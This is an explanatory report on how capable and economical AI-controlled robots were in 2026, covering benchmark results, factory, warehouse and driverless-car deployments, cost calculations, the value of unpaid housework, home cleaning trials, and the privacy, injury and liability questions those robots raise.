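Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by combining their results on many benchmarks. Language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground tracked from January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it gains from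 interest in such rankings.

It is not clear why the newest models are so good at using robots. A language model's skill with robots usually rises with its skill at coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 do much better than their coding scores predict. Playground believes their developers have trained them specifically to use robots. If so, the models may have needed some physical or simulated data after all, though probably far less than Goldberg's comparison implies.

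Robots controlled by AI models are still slow and expensive. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, attributes the slowness to internet delays and the time a model spends thinking between commands. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with real robots, the best language model succeeds in one attempt in ten. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, so a single attempt takes about three minutes. Playground calculates that the best system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, but about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

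### What the tests of 2026 found

In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The test had ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

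GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Those four tasks probably account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, leaving 21 in 60 attempts at the other six.

The models did worst at ordinary housework. In 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A dish has to fit into a narrow slot in a cramped space, and clothes change shape as the robot lifts them. The simulation can only approximate how real cloth behaves, so the laundry result is a less certain guide to real homes than the other results.

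The company XDOF ran a similar test with real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra tried each of 16 tasks 30 times, while people recorded failed grasps and collisions. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on average, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. The model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before in this test. According to the article, robot models in general do well at simple grasping and placing, but much worse at tasks that involve complex contact, tools or soft objects.

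Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2 are just as uneven, as reported in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A humanoid running the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, probably because the thread has to be lined up first. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, and picked objects up from a shelf in 76% and from the floor in 46%.

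None of these tests put a real robot in a room that was new to it. Artificial Analysis changed the rooms, but only in simulation. Physical Intelligence used real homes, but it was testing its own model. Most of the demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed included no new places or objects. The best evidence would come from an outside group testing several companies' robots in homes that were new to all of them.

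### From one step to a whole job

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a robot that does each step well can still fail at most of its jobs. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other and one failure spoils the job, then:

chance of finishing the job = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher might take 20 steps. A robot that succeeds at 96% of steps would finish the whole job 44% of the time (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44). At 99.9% per step, it would finish 98% of the time.

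| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 20 steps, with one retry after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 82% |
| 96% | 44% | 2% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do as well as one that makes far fewer mistakes. At 96% per step, a single retry raises the chance of finishing from 44% to 97%. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as breaking a glass. If a quarter of the failures were beyond repair, the chance of finishing would be about 80%. Failures also tend to repeat. A robot that can't see a clear glass the first time will probably miss it the second time too, so the last column of the table is a best case.

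This is partly why the first handling jobs for robots repeat one short step all day, such as folding a napkin. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help and got 99.4% of them right, or all but about five. A bad fold did not affect the next napkin. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans.

### Robots in paid work

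*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest model as a vision-language-action model with better dexterity, reliability and safety. The model's best-known test took place on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz factories in Germany and Hungary, where Apollo 2 humanoid robots took metal brackets out of containers and laid them in trays in the order they were needed on the line.

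Robots using Google's AI to sort car parts in Mercedes factories succeeded 96% of the time, as reported in the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*. According to the article, Google did not publish a comparison with people or disclose how long the test lasted, how fast the robots worked or how often people had to help them. These details matter because, at a 96% success rate, a robot that placed a bracket every 30 seconds would fail about every 12 minutes. One worker could perhaps look after several such robots, but could not leave them alone for a shift.

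The test was a proof of concept, and plans for humanoids in regular work are still modest. GXO, a logistics company, aims to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). CATL, a Chinese battery maker, already uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. It claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability, which would be impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag.

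Non-humanoid robots do far more paid work than humanoid ones. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, though most can do little by themselves. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads boxes from trucks and containers. Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99% and possibly 99.9%. At Stretch's current volume, those rates would mean about 800 to 8,000 failures a week across all sites. An employee still has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

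Speed also limits the gain. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. Those hours match a person's eight-hour shift only if the robot is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot that is four times slower does five hours' worth of work. Figure's humanoid was about four times slower than an average worker when it sorted parcels for an hour, with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

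Some factories may not gain much from more dexterous robots. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already split their work into narrow jobs for machines and thinking jobs for people, which leaves few tasks that need a dexterous robot. Smaller firms that can't afford a custom production line might benefit more. Building sites change every day, and robots there mostly do single steps, such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying.

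In health care, robots now mostly carry things. Aethon's T3 robots navigate hospitals with several floors. Handling patients is much harder, and even a robot that works can add to staff workload. Greengard describes care facilities in Japan where workers found they had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and most stopped using them within days.

### Driverless cars

Driving is probably the most advanced case of AI taking over a physical job in public places. Unlike housework, driving involves avoiding objects rather than handling them. Roads also have lane markings, signs and rules that every driver is supposed to follow. Even so, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has taken 17 years to get from its first prototypes to today's service.

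Waymo's cars give more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to a November 2026 article in Fortune. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large enough that a moderate bias in the comparison would not remove it.

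The evidence on deaths is much less certain. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over the same distance as Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars would need to drive several times as many miles to show reliably that they prevent deaths.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to run on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

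A human driver can easily understand a closed lane with police in front of it, even without having seen that closure before. The cars' safety record over 270 million miles did not rule out the mistake, because an average over ordinary driving reveals little about rare situations. A home robot would meet unusual situations far more often, since every kitchen is arranged differently and homes have nothing like road markings.

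Waymo can stop offering freeway rides and keep most of its business. Robot makers can limit their machines in the same way, by selling them to handle towels but not jeans, or to work in one aisle of a warehouse. Autonomous trucks have spread through remote mines this way, and thousands from Caterpillar and Komatsu are now at work. It is harder to limit a robot that does the job of a home carer or a builder's labourer, because that job is largely to deal with whatever comes up.

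## When a robot costs less than a person, at work and at home

Even a robot that copes with whatever comes up may cost more than the person who does the job now. The cost depends on how many hours the robot works, how fast it is and how much human help it needs:

cost of replacing one hour of human work = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours of use + upkeep per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

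Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts three years, needs $4,000 of upkeep a year and $5 of human supervision for each hour it runs, and works at half human speed. If a firm uses it for 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, the purchase price comes to $3.33 an hour and upkeep to $2. Supervision brings the total to $10.33 an hour. The robot needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so replacing an hour of human work costs about $21.

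A single household might use the same robot for 300 hours a year, a little under an hour a day. The price and upkeep would then come to almost $36 per hour of use, and replacing an hour of human work would cost about $81.

| Change to the assumptions | 2,000 hours a year | 300 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $81 |
| The robot costs $14,700 | $19 | $69 |
| The robot costs $50,000 | $31 | $148 |
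| It lasts six years | $17 | $59 |
| It needs no supervision | $11 | $71 |
| One operator, paid $20 an hour, controls it all the time | $51 | $111 |
| It works at a third of human speed | $31 | $122 |
| It works at full human speed | $10 | $41 |

When a robot works full time, its speed and the supervision it needs matter much more than its price. Even if the robot were free, each hour of human work it replaced would cost $14. In a home, the number of hours the robot works matters most, because the owner pays for it even when it is idle.

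### Current prices and wages

The prices in the table come from real products. NEO, a home humanoid from the Californian company 1X, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The Chinese company GigaAI wants to cut the hardware price of its SeeLight S1 to below $14,700 by June 2027, about half of today's cost, Tech360.tv reports. Tau Robotics, which runs a cleaning service in San Francisco, spends $50,000 to make each robot, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

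The lifetimes are guesses, because home humanoids are too new for anyone to know how long they last. Renting a NEO for 40 months costs about as much as buying one, so 1X probably expects it to last at least three years.

American cleaners and home care aides earned a median of about $17 an hour in May 2024, or roughly $20 with payroll taxes and benefits. In full-time use, the robot in the example would only match that cost, and many robots work at less than half human speed. Running it 20 hours a day would lower the cost to about $13, if it still lasted three years. On the same schedule, a robot at Morgan Stanley's 2024 price of about $200,000 would cost about $29 per hour of human work. Long hours are easier to arrange in a factory than in a home, and Barclays estimates that 90% of the 15,000 humanoids deployed in 2025 went to industrial settings such as factories and warehouses.

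In poorer countries, the robot has to compete with much lower wages. A cleaner booked through a Chinese app costs about $7 an hour. Even if supervision cost nothing, the example robot could match that price only if it cost about $9,000. Casual labourers in India earn around $5 a day, and the robot's upkeep alone would cost several times that. If robots spread first where wages are high, the gains from automating physical work will go mainly to rich countries for some time, unless robots become far cheaper or do work that people can't.

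When a robot needs constant remote control and works at half a cleaner's speed, a firm pays for two hours of an operator's time to replace one hour of the cleaner's. If both earn the same, the robot can save money only if it needs less than half of one operator's attention, and the saving also has to cover the cost of the machine.

The alternative is to hire operators where wages are lower. Teleoperation lets someone do a physical job such as cleaning from a computer in another country. The $5 an hour in the example would pay for a full-time operator in many places. Customers might get cheaper cleaning and operators better pay, but the work would take at least as many human hours as before.

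### What unpaid work is worth

At home, a robot usually competes with someone who isn't paid. To value that work, statisticians start with time-use surveys, which ask people to list what they did on the previous day and for how long. They then value each hour either at the wage of a cleaner or cook (the replacement-cost method) or at what the person could have earned in a paid job (the opportunity-cost method). If a lawyer who earns $100 an hour spends an hour vacuuming, the work is worth about $17 by replacement cost and $100 by opportunity cost.

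Most official estimates value unpaid household work at replacement cost. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis priced the hours at housekeepers' wages and estimated that counting household production would have raised GDP by 37% in 1965 and 23% in 2014. Britain's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household work at £1.24 trillion in 2016, or 63% of GDP. Its figure is so high partly because it priced many services at what families would pay to buy them. The International Labour Organization used minimum wages and arrived at about 9% of world GDP in 2018. The estimates depend heavily on the method, but even 9% of GDP is about the share that the whole health sector makes up in a typical rich country.

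Women do most of this work. The International Labour Organization estimated that they do about three quarters of the world's unpaid care work, which includes housework. In the American time-use survey, nearly half of women and about a fifth of men do any cleaning or laundry on an average day.

The totals also include childcare, shopping and driving, which a cleaning robot would not do. If robots took over a quarter of all unpaid work in the United States, that work would be worth about 6% of GDP a year at the 2014 valuation, before paying for the robots. That is far more than the 0.9% saved by cutting health care costs by 5%. Two adults together do roughly 2,000 hours of unpaid work a year, so a quarter would be 500 hours, and a half-speed robot would need 1,000 hours to do it. At that level of use, the example robot costs about $31 per hour of human work, nearly twice a cleaner's wage. A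 home robot becomes better value as it learns more chores, because its owner can spread the price over more hours. Its slowness also matters less at home, where it can work while everyone is out.

### Why GDP would barely notice

Suppose a couple rent a NEO for about $6,000 a year to do chores they used to do themselves. GDP includes the rent but not the chores, and the couple probably spend $6,000 less on other things, so GDP hardly changes. If one of them spends 100 of the saved hours doing paid work at $40 an hour, GDP rises by about $4,000. If they read or sleep instead, they are better off but GDP stays the same. If the robot instead replaced a paid cleaner, GDP could fall until the cleaner found other work.

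Buying a service has a more visible effect on measured consumption. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says many of its first customers had not employed cleaners before, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). When these customers pay $30 for an hour of vacuuming they used to do themselves, measured consumption rises by $30, even if the floor is no cleaner.

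The washing machine is the best historical example of what people do with the time a machine saves them. In the 1940s, an American government agency that promoted electricity on farms timed a woman washing and ironing 38 pounds of laundry. By hand, the washing took about four hours and the ironing four and a half. With electric machines, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three quarters.

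Housework fell by less than such a large saving would suggest. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of prime working age did only about six hours less of it a week in 1965 than in 1900, although the saving should have freed most of a day each week. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* that as machines made each task easier, families expected cleaner clothes and houses, and women took over work that servants and laundries had done. Part of the gain went into more washing, which GDP doesn't count either.

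Women did eventually do more paid work. Ramey found that their housework fell by another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005, as many more of them took jobs. Using an economic model, Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu calculated in 2005 that cheaper appliances could explain about half of the rise in married women's employment over the twentieth century. Others give more weight to rising wages, contraception and changing attitudes. These effects are hard to separate from that of appliances because they all changed over the same decades. If home robots follow the same path, their effect on GDP could take decades to appear, and people might use much of the benefit to raise their standards at home, such as by having fresh sheets every day.

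### The home trials of 2026

Several companies now send robots into homes or plan to:

| Robot | Place | Price | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau Robotics | San Francisco, Los Angeles | $30 an hour | a remote operator for every robot |
| Gatsby | San Francisco | $150 a visit | one clean described as fully autonomous; remote operators may be involved |
| X Square | Beijing, Shenzhen | $22 for three hours | a cleaner or supervisor in the home |
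| SeeLight S1 | Wuhan | free trials planned | not disclosed |
| 1X NEO | United States | $20,000, or $499 a month | a remote operator, at least for difficult chores |

Companies offering such services are betting that humanoids can cope with the clutter of ordinary homes, where earlier automation struggled (Frandino, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). Tau has gone furthest in selling the idea. It launched in late July and had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month (Min, 2026, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*). Its robots vacuum, clear clutter, take out rubbish and wipe surfaces, and can move chairs and laundry baskets out of the way.

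One trained operator controls each robot throughout the visit, seeing the home through its cameras. The operator decides when to let the robot work alone and when to take over (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). Tau has not said what share of the work the robots do alone. Koch told CBS News that a robot doesn't know where to vacuum or how to climb stairs, and that people mostly direct it. He expects to phase out the operators in 2028 or 2029.

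In July, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg told ABC News he would be "very surprised" if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. Language models became much better at controlling robots in the autumn, but in December Maxam still described a person operating every robot. By then Tau was offering visits of up to three hours, usually with two robots, and had expanded to Los Angeles.

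The price almost certainly doesn't cover Tau's costs. If a $50,000 robot lasts three years, needs $4,000 of upkeep a year and has an operator who earns $20 an hour, it costs about $30 for each hour it works, even if it works 2,000 hours a year. The price then leaves nothing for the van, delivery staff or time spent in traffic. Tau's robots also work far fewer than 2,000 hours a year. Fifty one-hour visits would take one robot little more than a working week, and KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) counted eight robots in August, most of them in use for development.

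Tau hopes to do 1,000 cleans a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each clean took two robots an hour and the robots spent half their time travelling, Tau would need about 100 robots and 50 full-time operators. At $30 per robot, customers would pay $60 per clean. If the robots worked at half a person's speed, that would buy about as much cleaning as one person does in an hour.

The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) notes that the report of a fully autonomous clean by Gatsby in May comes from the company itself. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* points out that Gatsby has not explained what a remote operator can see or whether the company stores video. One successful clean would in any case be weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

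In China, X Square offers a wheeled robot with two long arms through a household services app. At the service's launch in March, a professional cleaner and a robot worked together for three hours for 74 yuan, about half the usual price of a cleaner alone (Shenzhen Daily, *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen*, 2026). By May, the price was 148 yuan, the same as for a cleaner (Hu, *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, 2026). When Hu's newspaper booked a visit, the robot came with a human supervisor, took about six minutes to arrange four books, and could not sweep or mop.

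The robot worked at a twelfth of human speed, assuming a person would arrange the books in 30 seconds. That speed raises the example robot's cost in the formula to about $124 per hour of human work, even in full-time use. X Square had taken more than 400 orders, but its supervisor said most customers were curious about robots, including people who wanted to film them. A cleaner who worked beside one told AFP that it had "reduced the workload a bit", according to Citizen Digital's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*.

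It is unclear whether the planned trial in 100 Wuhan homes took place. In early June, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that GigaAI would lend 100 robots to ordinary households for free from the third quarter, and that more than 2,000 people had already written to the company, many to sign up. A day earlier, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) had relayed a report that the first 100 were already in household testing. But the robots it described were making breakfast and folding clothes in a model apartment, after less than a month of training there.

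Humanoid Guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* gives a different timetable, in which the first 100 robots go to employees' homes and the free trials in Wuhan follow in the first half of 2027. The company says the S1 plans and carries out chores by itself. It has not published how often people step in, and how well a robot does in an apartment where it has practised does not show how it would do in a stranger's.

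NEO, made by 1X, is the best-known home humanoid on sale. According to Fortune (2025), a remote employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot's every move when 1X began taking orders in October 2025, and 1X expected it to do most chores by itself in 2026. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO when orders opened saw it do nothing autonomously.

1X has been sending robots from its new factory to internal testing before customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries, and 1X tells buyers in *NEO Factory* that some will get their robot this year and others later. There will be no good evidence that NEO can do most chores by itself until outsiders have used one at home for a few months.

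### Injuries, cameras and who pays for mistakes

A factory robot usually works behind a fence and stops when its power is cut, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright, so it falls. Goldberg told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look and may thrash about as they try to get up, hitting anyone nearby. He would not let one near a small child. The robots' grippers can also pinch.

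Tau's operators watch for people who come too close and can put the robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. The robots from X Square and GigaAI have wheels, so they avoid most of the risk of falling but can't climb stairs.

Nobody knows yet how common injuries will be. If a robot seriously hurt someone once in every 10,000 hours, there would have been only about a 0.5% chance of such an injury during Tau's first 50 visits. With an average claim of $50,000, that rate would still add $5 to the cost of each hour the robot worked. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would add $10 to the cost of doing what a person does in an hour.

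Privacy is a more immediate problem, because the companies want the video as much as they want the customers. Tau's robots record every visit with cameras on the head and both wrists, and customers can't opt out. Tau trains its models on the footage without blurring faces. It keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and it can't remove a visit from a model already trained on it, KTVU reports. Customers also grant Tau a perpetual licence to the footage. Tau says recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", according to The Gadgeteer.

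Tau keeps its robots' microphones off, does not use facial recognition, and keeps the robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Live video goes only to operators in Tau's building, but staff can view stored video from elsewhere, and an outside company helps label it.

In 2022 MIT Technology Review revealed that images from test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up on social media after workers hired to label the images shared them. The people in those homes had agreed to be recorded. The OECD includes 1X's home robot NEO in its list of AI incidents and hazards because of similar concerns, although *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) notes that nobody has reported actual harm.

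Liability is simpler when a person operates the robot remotely. If the operator knocks over a vase, the company is normally responsible for its employee's mistake, as it would be with a human cleaner. If the robot knocks it over on its own, the customer may have to show that the product was defective, which is hard when the AI model controlling it behaves differently in every room. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly cover software, including AI, and can make it easier for an injured person to prove a defect in complex cases.

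American rules are only starting to develop. KQED reports on a proposal in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, to require permits for humanoid robots, partly to collect data on risks such as fires and lost jobs. For now, Tau deals with much of the problem in its contract, which requires an adult to be at home for the whole visit. The customer can't go out while the robot cleans, which removes one of the main attractions of having a cleaner.

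### Caring for older people

Older people who need help at home might gain most from a capable robot. A couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning were among those who wrote to GigaAI, and Tau also plans to move into elderly care. But a mistake in this work can do much more harm than one in vacuuming, since a single fall can break a hip. In a care home where staff help residents in and out of bed 300 times a day, a robot that succeeded 99.9% of the time would fail about twice a week.

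The robots that care homes use today mostly do easier things, such as watching for movement in bed at night. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, kept them more easily, and had fewer residents with pressure sores or in restraints. These homes may have been better run to begin with, and other Japanese facilities soon stopped using theirs, but the pattern suggests that these robots can improve care without reducing staff.

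In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested Paro, a companion robot shaped like a seal that responds to touch, with 415 residents who had dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to sessions with Paro, sessions with the same seal switched off, or usual care. Paro improved residents' mood and reduced their agitation compared with usual care. It was better than the switched-off seal only at holding their attention, so much of the benefit probably came from having something soft to hold.

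A home robot may be better judged by how long it delays a move to a nursing home than by what it saves on cleaning. A nursing home in the United States costs about $10,000 a month, so a robot that costs $12,000 a year to run would pay for itself if it let someone stay at home about five weeks longer. But people usually move because they need help with washing, dressing and using the toilet, or because dementia makes it unsafe to live alone, and no home robot on sale can provide that care.
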